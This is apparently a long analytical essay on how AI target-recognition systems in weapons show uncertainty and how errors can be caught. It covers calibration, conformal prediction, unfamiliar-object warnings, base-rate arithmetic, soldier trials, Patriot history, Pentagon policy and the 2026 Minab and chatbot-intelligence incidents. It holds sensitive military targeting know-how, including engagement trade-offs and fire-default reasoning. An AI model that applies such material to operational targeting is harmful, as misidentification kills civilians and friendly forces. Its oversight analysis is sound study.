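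Hekler and colleagues found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of newer networks fell as the photographs were degraded. This was largely because the networks began underconfident and harder images pushed them towards overconfidence, so the two errors cancelled out. Temperature scaling corrected the initial underconfidence but not the shift towards overconfidence. At the two most severe levels of degradation, it left one network, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without scaling. The older and newer designs also ranked differently on medical images. Good calibration on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on radar or infrared images.

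Roschewitz and colleagues provide the best evidence that some remedies still work when conditions change. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. After the change, ensembles were better calibrated than single models. Including some unrelated photographs of textures when setting the temperature improved a single model's calibration after the change, but it often made the confidence scores less accurate on familiar images. A crew might therefore see needlessly low scores in ordinary conditions.

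Ensembles helped less in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, and for one network they made results worse under the heaviest cloud. Much of the difference may be because these ensembles shared one unchanged network and varied only the final layer, while Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models. This suggests that a useful ensemble needs several full networks, which a small drone may not have the computing power to run.

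### Lists of possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list. It works on top of any network, and the simplest version has three steps:

1. For each labelled image in a calibration set, record the score that the network gave to the correct label.
2. Find the cut-off that 90 percent of those scores reach.
3. For a new image, list every label that reaches the cut-off.

Over many new images like those in the calibration set, at least 90 percent of the lists will contain the true label, provided the cut-off is corrected slightly for the size of the set. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, which produces longer lists.

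At a temperature of 2, the real launcher's scores are 0.82 for launcher, 0.11 for truck and 0.07 for bus. The crane's are 0.76, 0.13 and 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.12, the console shows "launcher" for the first vehicle and "launcher or truck" for the second. This is an improvement for the operator, who has a reason to look again at the second vehicle and knows which alternative to look for. But it depends on a lucky choice of cut-off, since 0.15 would give "launcher" for both vehicles.

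The guarantee holds only for images like the calibration images, and no list can include "crane" if the network has no such label. The guarantee is also an average over all vehicles, so if launchers are 2 percent of the traffic, the system could leave "launcher" off the list for every one of them and still meet a 90 percent guarantee.

An operator must also decide what to do with a list of possible labels. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use one is not well defined, since the list does not show how likely each label is. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert who always picked the right label if it was on the list and, at the other extreme, a person who guessed among the listed labels. The expert can use a long list, but a guesser with a two-label list is right only half the time at best. An analyst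 with a clear image is closer to the expert, and a crew looking at a symbol on a map is closer to the guesser.

Waiting for a convenient list can also mislead an operator. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (2026) deals with an analyst who recomputes the list as data arrive and chooses when to stop, which requires a stronger guarantee than the usual one. An operator who watched the list change from frame to frame and acted once it shrank to "launcher" would face a similar problem.

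### Warnings about unfamiliar objects

Other software tries to detect out-of-distribution inputs directly, so that the console can show "unknown". The simplest methods use the logits before softmax discards their size. One of them, the energy score, is the natural logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. That sum was 413.5 for the real launcher and 94.4 for the crane, so their energy scores were 6.0 and 4.5. A console that showed "unknown" for scores below 5 would flag the crane but not the launcher.

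The crane is easy to tell from a real launcher here because the invented numbers give it low logits. If its chassis had produced the same logits as a real launcher, no method of this kind could tell them apart. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of all such methods and gives near-lookalikes as the example.

Feature-based methods compare the network's internal response to an object with its responses to the training images, and give a warning if the response is far from all of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither these methods nor logit methods test whether the object is new, which is what the operator wants to know. Feature-based methods test whether the network's response is unusual, and logit methods test whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. A network that learned only to tell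 cars from trucks, for example, may respond to a dog much as it does to an ordinary truck.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A feature-based method separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, where guessing would score 0.5. In larger networks, even a detector that had seen examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate them. Li and colleagues conclude that bigger models, ensembles and extra training on unusual images do not solve this problem.

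That is probably too pessimistic as a guide to engineering, since Lee and colleagues' earlier-layer method filtered out many more unfamiliar objects than the softmax score did. However, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) warns that detectors of unfamiliar input do worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as remote sensing.

A correct warning that an object is unfamiliar does not tell the operator why. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that common methods separated familiar images from several kinds of unfamiliar ones, but gave the unfamiliar kinds overlapping scores. Dust on the lens and a new type of truck could therefore trigger the same warning.

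Sometimes the system can explain the cause without using the network. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicles taken from different heights. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training images were taken from an angle 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

Shaya then simulated an incomplete reference library. Thirty of the vehicles had training images at the test angle, and ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9 percent of the images of those ten and mislabeled 89.5 percent as one of the other thirty vehicles. When no vehicle had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 percent, so adding those images for thirty vehicles made the network less accurate on the other ten. Shaya calls these wrong answers confident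 but reports only label counts, not confidence scores.

Because the radar's viewing angle is always known, Shaya proposes that the system compute how far that angle is from the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A console could show "nearest launcher image: 45 degrees away", which would warn the operator and give the reason. The same method would work for darkness, range or region if developers know what their training data lacked. It would not flag an image of the crane taken on a clear day from a familiar angle.

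### Right about one alert in six

All these scores can still mislead when targets are rare, as with the two launchers among 200 crane trucks. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, and one track in 500 is hostile. Among 100,000 tracks, the detector flags 190 of the 200 hostile ones and 998 of the 99,800 harmless ones. So 190 of its 1,188 alerts, or 16 percent, are correct.

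share of alerts that are right = (0.95 × 0.002) / (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 0.16

| Hostile tracks | Correct alerts per 100,000 tracks | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| 1 in 500 | 190 | 998 | 16% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |

The detector is the same in every row. If its developers had calibrated it on a test set in which half the tracks were hostile, 99 percent of its alerts on that set would have been right, and a displayed confidence of 0.99 would have been accurate. In the district with one hostile track in 500, the console would show the same 0.99, but five out of six alerts would be wrong.

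An operator deciding what to do about an alert needs the 16 percent figure, which is the share of alerts that are right. The 95 percent figure is the share of hostile tracks the detector finds, which matters when the operator wonders whether a screen without alerts is safe. A reasonable display would read "about 1 in 6 alerts like this is right" and show the assumed share of hostile tracks beside it. Somebody has to supply that share from intelligence or recent experience, and it may change within an hour when an attack begins. A range would often reflect this uncertainty better than a single figure.

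This display also has drawbacks. A crew that sees "1 in 6" all day may begin to ignore alerts, even though an alert makes a track 80 times more likely to be hostile than it was before. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, agreement between the two would raise the probability that the track is hostile from 16 percent to about 95 percent, so the low number is a reason to check the alert rather than dismiss it.

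The confidence figure also applies to alerts in general, not to the particular object on the screen, so a warning that the object is unfamiliar should appear separately and not as a small deduction from the score. The crew will probably act on whatever number they get, much as the West Point cadets trusted an adviser more because of how it was described.

### Soldiers with a threat display

US Army researchers have tested two generations of target display on soldiers in virtual reality. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), they analysed data from 40 active-duty soldiers, all men. Each soldier guarded an entry point while a figure in uniform walked towards him from 50 or 100 metres away. He had to decide from the camouflage whether to shoot or let the figure pass. The researchers blended a friendly and an enemy pattern so that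 some uniforms were easy to identify and others almost impossible. The soldiers also had to report civilians who appeared in nearby windows.

Each soldier did 24 trials with no aid, 24 with a yellow box around the figure and 24 with a soft yellow glow. The aid did not show whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, and it wrongly marked about a third of the civilians walking about.

Neither kind of highlighting noticeably changed accuracy or how quickly soldiers first looked at the figure. Across all three display conditions, soldiers were wrong 6.6 percent of the time with the clear uniforms, 12.2 percent with the partly blended ones and 50 percent with the near-even blends, the rate expected from guessing. Highlighting did not noticeably reduce the number of civilians they spotted either. The glow frustrated soldiers more than having no aid did, and several said it hurt their eyes.

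The lack of benefit is not very surprising. The human figure could emerge from only four places, so finding him was easy and the hard part was identifying him. A box marking a vehicle already in plain view would help a weapon operator about as little.

The researchers recommended showing the software's uncertainty next to the box, and Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tried this in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part, and the team analyzed data from 29 after excluding those who felt unwell, performed very badly, had incomplete data or kept closing their eyes. Each soldier used three displays: a plain box, a box with a horizontal bar, and a box with a row of ten dots. The bar or dots filled to show how likely the figure was to be an enemy, so a 75 percent estimate filled three-quarters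 of the bar or eight dots.

The estimate changed ten times a second. It jumped about when the software was unsure and settled as the figure came closer, so a soldier could see the uncertainty as movement without reading a statistic. The dots were based on research showing that people understand counts better than percentages. The researchers expected both displays to improve accuracy, and the dots to improve it most.

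They also tried to speed up decisions by awarding points on screen, moving the far starting position in to 75 metres and adding a small chance in any trial that an enemy would shoot first and end it early. Decisions took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in the earlier study.

The new displays did not clearly improve accuracy. Across all three displays, the estimated error rate was 48 percent for the near-even blends, 30 percent for the partly blended uniforms and 27 percent for the clear ones. Soldiers made more errors when the figure started farther away (40 percent versus 30 percent). The error rate for clear uniforms was about four times that in the slower study, which is consistent with haste causing errors, but other details of the task also changed.

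The displays did change which mistakes soldiers made. The table shows the estimated errors for clear uniforms. A wrong "enemy" answer means shooting a friend, and a wrong "friendly" answer means letting an enemy through.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m | Bar | 10% | 27% |
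| 50 m | Dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m | Bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m | Dots | 33% | 37% |

With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, and they were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues think this caution comes from military training to avoid friendly fire. At 50 metres, soldiers were cautious with every display. At 75 metres, they were no longer cautious when they had the bar or the dots, which the researchers take as a sign that soldiers relied more on the aid when they could not see well.

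Relying more on the aid at long range makes sense if it is better than the eye there. But the researchers had programmed the estimate to be least accurate when the target was far away, so the soldiers seem to have relied on it most when it was least accurate. The bar's movement was supposed to show this, but it apparently did not make them more cautious. The evidence is thin because the plausible ranges for wrong "enemy" answers at 75 metres overlap, at 6 to 34 percent with the plain box and 20 to 47 percent with the dots. If the pattern is real, the display made soldiers about twice as likely to be wrong when they decided to shoot at a distant target.

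A programming error delayed the far figures by about a second, so the researchers could not analyse whether reading the bar or the dots slowed anyone down. They also did not test an aid that failed in an unexpected way, as a detector would on a crane.

### Telling people about the limits

Developers could also warn users before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 members of the British public, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin marks that might be cancer. Each case came with a score for how likely the mark was to be cancerous, a saliency map, and a reliability score showing whether the image resembled the training data. Participants therefore had both a confidence figure and a warning about unfamiliar inputs.

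Participants received different introductions to the AI. Some saw no examples, others saw confident or unconfident ones, and one group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the answer. Only this warning reliably affected how well people's trust ratings of individual cases matched the AI's accuracy, and the effect was small. The introductions together explained about 3 percent of the variation in those ratings, while the set of cases a person saw explained about 31 percent.

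People did not get better at judging the AI over the 15 cases, but they never found out which answers had been right. Weapon crews often lack that feedback too, so a few weeks of use may teach them little about when to trust a confidence score.

Some cases had conflicting signals, such as a cancer score of 98 out of 100 with a reliability score of 11. A crane scored at 0.95 with an "unfamiliar" warning would present the same conflict. The analysis of trust does not examine these cases separately, so it is unclear whether people noticed the low score or relied on the high one.

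### Which step each display helps

The displays help with different steps of noticing an error, identifying it, choosing an action and acting in time.

| Display | Step it can help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score, from one network or an ensemble | Noticing doubtful labels in familiar conditions | Can stay high in bad weather and on lookalikes |
| List of possible labels | Identifying the error, by naming alternatives to check | Cannot name anything outside the network's labels |
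| Unfamiliar-object warning | Noticing | Misses lookalikes and does not give the cause |
| Distance from the nearest reference image | Noticing, and identifying one cause | Covers only gaps that developers know about |
| Share of alerts that are right here | Choosing whether to act or check further | Depends on an estimate of how common targets are |
| Moving bar or dots | Choosing, in principle | No clear gain in accuracy with soldiers, and less caution at long range |
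| Briefing on limits | Noticing, slightly | Small effect |

No experiment here shows that any of these displays helps a crew act in time. A single number or a warning light takes the least time to read, which is an advantage in air defence, while a list of labels suits an analyst who can zoom in on the picture. Showing everything at once would leave the crew to reconcile the signals, with 3.3 seconds to do it if the Army's simulation is representative.

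## Catching or containing errors without an explanation

After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear plants stopped relying on operators to diagnose an accident before responding to it. Under the old procedures, operators first decided what had happened, such as a small leak or a broken steam pipe, and then followed the instructions for that event. If they chose the wrong event, they could follow its instructions perfectly and still damage the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore had plants write emergency procedures that start from symptoms, meaning readings that matter whatever the cause. Weapon crews have much less time than reactor crews, so they could benefit even more from safeguards that don't require a diagnosis.

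### Procedures that start from symptoms

The procedures for Westinghouse reactors list six conditions that must hold in any accident, in order of priority: the chain reaction has stopped, the core is cool, the steam generators are removing heat, the reactor vessel is sound, the containment building is sound, and there is enough coolant. For each condition, a short decision tree of instrument readings ends in a colour. Green means the condition holds, and red means the crew must leave its current procedure and restore the condition. One person works through the trees repeatedly while the others deal with the accident they think they have, so the checks continue even if the diagnosis is wrong.

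A similar rule governs when operators may cut back the emergency injection of water. The coolant must be well below its boiling point, the steam generators must be able to remove heat, the pressure must be steady or rising, and the pressurizer must hold enough water. The crew at Three Mile Island acted mainly on the pressurizer's water level. When they cut the injection, the pressure was falling, the steam generators were getting no water, and the coolant was about a minute from boiling. Because three of the four conditions were unmet, following the rule would have kept the pumps on without the crew needing to know about the stuck valve.

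In 1982 the NRC also required a safety parameter display in every control room. It brings together a few values on the chain reaction, core cooling, the coolant system, radioactivity and the containment building, so that a crew facing a hundred alarms can see what matters most.

It is hard to measure how much these changes helped. No US commercial reactor has melted its core since 1979, but plants improved their training, staffing and instruments over the same years, and serious accidents are too rare for a comparison. Simulator studies provide better evidence. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied crews at two plants in 38 simulated emergencies. In some, the written procedures did not fully cover the situation, and crews coped because they worked out what was happening. Symptom-based procedures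 therefore reduce the need for diagnosis but do not remove it.

Crews can also hesitate to follow such a rule. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. The procedure called for an emergency method of cooling the core that would have spilled radioactive water inside the containment building. The supervisor held off, expecting the normal supply to return within minutes, and it did. The rules also depend on working instruments. At Fukushima in 2011, flooding cut power to most of the instruments, and a water gauge on one reactor later read far too high.

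The biggest obstacle to copying this in weapons is that a reactor crew nearly always knows the safe course, which is to keep the core covered and cool. A crew that doubts a target label has no course it knows to be safe, because holding fire is safe if the target is an airliner but may be fatal if it is a missile.

A weapon console could still display a few values that do not depend on the label, such as the weapon's current mode, whether the link to headquarters works, whether the target has answered an IFF query, and how many targets the detector has reported in the past hour compared with a normal hour. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no link and no IFF reply. A rule that treated any missile label as unconfirmed in those conditions might have stopped them, but it would also have applied to every real missile, since missiles do not answer IFF queries.

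### A second source that can disagree

A second sensor can expose an error even when nobody knows its cause. Its value depends on whether its mistakes differ from the first sensor's. The detector in the earlier example flags 95 percent of hostile tracks and 1 percent of harmless ones, in a district where one track in 500 is hostile. A second source with the same error rates would repeat some of the detector's false alarms if the same thing fooled both.

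| Share of false alarms that the second source repeats for the same reason | Alerts confirmed by both that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One in ten | 62% |
| Half | 26% |
| All | 15% |

Even a few shared mistakes make comparing two systems much less effective, because the comparison can't catch them. Two networks trained on the same photographs probably share many mistakes. A radar and a camera should share fewer, though a good decoy could fool both.

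Firing only when both sources agree also raises the share of hostile tracks the crew misses from 5 percent to nearly 10. Software can make this check almost instantly by comparing two sensors, but asking a distant headquarters may take longer than the engagement lasts.

Observers can agree and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy, so the reports from the snipers and the machine-gun team may not have been independent.

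Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting machines decide whether to kill. Flagging contradictions is a promising use of software because the operator needs to learn only that two sources conflict. It would not help when every source contains the same error.

### Teaching crews to question a label

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army tried to make its crews better at doubting the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, describes how that effort went.

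The Army rewrote the software and tested having a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, rather than two people in a van, decide when to fire. The centre resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. A larger team can gather more information, but the Vincennes had such a room and a wrong label still spread among the people in it. Hawley adds that the Army first had to show that the new centre could decide in time. He puts the decision time in the Tornado case at under 10 seconds, far less than the minute suggested in other accounts.

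The unit trained for the test of this package from late 2005 to the summer of 2006 and completed its training events without reaching its performance targets. During the test, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than its training standard prepared them for.

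This result is weak evidence against teaching crews to question labels, because the crews had not learned to do it well. It does show that this skill is hard to teach. Hawley also found that testers had treated operators' performance as secondary. Developers had assumed that Patriot crews would make up for the software's known classification errors, and no test had checked whether they could. The Army later began revising its courses to emphasize deliberate practice and active thinking over drills.

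Even a crew that is good at questioning labels needs time to do it, and will often lose a 10-second engagement if it questions every one. A crew that has learned to distrust the system may also reject correct warnings. Teaching crews about particular traps, such as "this label sometimes means a jet", has smaller drawbacks, though instructors would have to revise a neural network's list after every update.

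### Withholding labels and limiting the search

Software can also decline to name a target when its confidence score is low or a detector of unfamiliar input gives a warning. This helps only when those signals accompany the software's errors, and they often don't with lookalikes such as the crane truck.

Someone must also check the cases in which the software withholds a label. If a detector examines 600 vehicles an hour and withholds the label on one in ten, the operator gets one vehicle a minute and can keep up at 20 seconds per check. If fog makes the software withhold half its labels, the operator gets five a minute, which take 100 seconds to check. The safeguard then fails in the conditions it was added for, unless the crew can slow the flow of vehicles or accept that some will go unchecked.

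Limits on where a weapon may search work without any judgment about the individual target. The expected number of mistaken targets is roughly

mistaken targets = lookalikes per square kilometre × area searched × share of lookalikes mislabelled

If the district with 200 crane trucks covers 100 square kilometres, and the detector mistakes one crane in 20 for a launcher, a weapon that searches the whole district will find about ten false launchers. With the same detector, a weapon confined to two square kilometres will find 0.2 on average. But a real launcher parked at random has only a 2 percent chance of being inside the smaller area, so the crew needs other intelligence about where to look, and the launcher may drive away before the weapon arrives. Time limits similarly reduce false detections, because a weapon that waits over a road for five minutes will meet fewer passing cranes than one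 that waits for an hour.

Designers can also restrict the type of target. Wood notes that close-in defence guns rely mainly on an object's speed and heading, so a slow bus cannot meet their criteria, however strange it looks. But such a limit can fail if its criteria are too broad. Patriot's category of anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a Tornado jet.

### Holding fire and calling back a shot

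A weapon that holds fire unless a person approves converts an unfinished diagnosis into a missed target instead of a mistaken killing. Whether this is the better error depends on how likely the alert is to be right. Let p be that probability, W the harm of a wrong shot and M the harm of letting a threat through. Firing does less harm on average only if

p > W / (W + M)

If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire only when the alert is more likely right than wrong. In the district where one track in 500 is hostile, an alert is right 16 percent of the time, so holding fire is better. If an attack begins and half of the tracks are hostile, an alert from the same detector is right 99 percent of the time, and firing is better.

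The best default therefore changes when an attack starts, and somebody has to notice the attack. A mass attack also leaves too little time to check every target. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and one officer needs 10 seconds for each, the officer can check six. Under a hold-fire default, the other 14 get through unless another weapon stops them. Under a fire default, the system engages all 20, along with any friendly aircraft it has mislabelled. Crews could switch defaults in advance for a limited time or sector, but the standby order of 2003 failed when people lost track of which mode was in force.

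Wood assumes that countries acting in good faith will set their systems to avoid wrong targets, even if that means missing some real ones. Wood bases this on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. The assumption is reasonable for attacks on people and vehicles, but less convincing for a ship's last line of defence against missiles, where the crew's lives depend on speed.

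The ability to abort in flight gives the crew extra seconds to catch an error after they decide to fire, without delaying the shot. But an abort uses up an interceptor, and if the label was right, there may be no time for another shot. It also requires a working link to the weapon and someone still looking for a reason to stop. The crew in the F/A-18 case had the means to abort but did not realize in time that they needed to.

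### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them clear feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must help operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

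Several of the directive's provisions limit the harm from errors without requiring anyone to explain them. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link, it must not choose a target that an authorized person has not already selected. If jamming cuts a drone's link, for example, the drone may finish attacking the chosen vehicle but may not switch to the one next to it. The operator cannot enforce this rule without a link, so it has to be built into the software and tested before launch.

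The directive also requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. A program could arguably meet this requirement with engineers who can explain a failure afterwards, even if the operator cannot. The Pentagon requires a special senior-level review for most autonomous weapons, but not for operator-supervised systems that strike objects, not people, to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks.

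International texts deal more with duties than with operators' screens. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. It also requires states to review new weapons for legality. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states adopt binding limits on autonomous weapons' targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use, with enough supervision for people to intervene in time. The non-binding, US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) calls for training that reduces automation bias and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

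None of these texts sets a numerical requirement, such as a minimum time for review or a share of errors that operators must catch in testing. A system with a clear screen and a trained crew could satisfy them and still give the crew too little time for review. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

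### Wrong data in two cases from 2026

In two incidents that became public in 2026, the problem was in the intelligence that people and software relied on. No one has reported that a network misread an image in either case.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in the spring, during the US war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. They had found that an analyst produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, according to CNN's text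 as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot was therefore working from a document rather than a picture of the ship. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that it is unclear how the analyst reached the conclusion and what led officials to discover the mistake. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

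Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, but the commanders who acted on the report may not have known that a chatbot was involved. They needed to know the source of the claim more than the chatbot's reasoning. The military caught the error because boarding a ship takes time to prepare, which gave someone a chance to check. An air-defence crew does not have that time. Even so, the operation was only narrowly averted, and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports officials' warning that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

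Nobody caught the other error before a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, while a UN mission later counted 157 dead. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images.

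*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military's intelligence record was out of date. Even a perfect visual detector would not have corrected that record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that people or systems missed a note identifying the site as a school. Commanders can order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone carried out this check.

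The role of the Maven Smart System is also unsettled. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated part in the operation, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) have since examined whether the strike violated the laws of war in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. The UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime.

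The US struck about 1,000 targets that day, or one every 86 seconds on average, though teams had prepared many of them beforehand and worked in parallel. A large target list still makes it more likely that nobody will recheck an old record. A limit on the area would not have helped, because the missile presumably hit the place planners had chosen. Aborting the strike would have required someone to learn during the missile's flight that the building was a school.

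Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Rechecking could work if the files already contain the correct information, as the missed note suggests, but it is not an independent check if the software consults the same outdated record twice. A recent satellite image, or a rule that removes any site a person has not confirmed within a set number of months, would better test whether the record is still accurate, and neither requires an explanation from the software.

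### Is explainability overrated?

Wood has other arguments against explanations on the battlefield besides the comparison with dogs. When no one is supervising a weapon, an explanation during its mission is useless because nobody is there to read it. An explanation before the mission would have to list everything the weapon might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. When someone is supervising, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused the error, while a full one takes too long and may require a computer scientist to understand.

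Some explanations also look convincing when they should not. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which the saliency map for why a network saw a husky in a photograph is almost identical to the map for why the same photograph might show a flute.

Wood's most original worry is that commanders may treat a system's ability to explain itself as a "check box" and assume that anybody with general training can run it, or that operators can move freely between similar systems. They would then cut the long practice with one system that, in Wood's view, makes it safe. Wood wants each system, or each small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler. This would be expensive, and the Patriot experience suggests that armies are more likely to give the job to junior crews with little training.

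Wood accepts that explanations help designers and investigators, so the disagreement is about whether they help operators at the console. The Pentagon and the Red Cross both consider explainability important for responsible use, and DARPA promised that its program would give operators a way to know when a system would fail.

Defenders of explanation have a good reply if they count more than heat maps as explanation. An operator can often use the source of a claim without understanding the model that produced it. Wood attributes the Vincennes crew's failure to poor teamwork and excessive confidence, not opacity. But the "F-14" label on the large screen did not show that it came from an IFF box still set to receive replies from around an airfield the airliner had left. "Source: Mode II reply, Bandar Abbas" would have been a kind of explanation, and short enough to read in a gun battle. In the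 ship case, "source: chatbot reading of the manifest" at the top of the report might have prompted someone to check it days earlier.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent study of soldiers, tested something close to this with a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. According to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), adding explainable features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful judgments. A reader who commented on Schneier's post says these features were three pieces of source data shown with each strike scenario, and that seeing them weakened participants' preference for human analysts.

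The finding counts against Wood's view that explanations matter little to users, because a few facts about the source changed how serving personnel treated a recommendation. Whether the change was an improvement is less clear, since more trust in a wrong recommendation would lead to deaths. The abstract reports shifts in trust but gives no figure for wrong recommendations caught.

The results also fit poorly with disputed reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Another commenter suggests that people may be more careful when researchers are watching. The experiment may equally have captured what soldiers think of AI advice when they consider one case at a time, rather than what they do with the fiftieth target of a shift.
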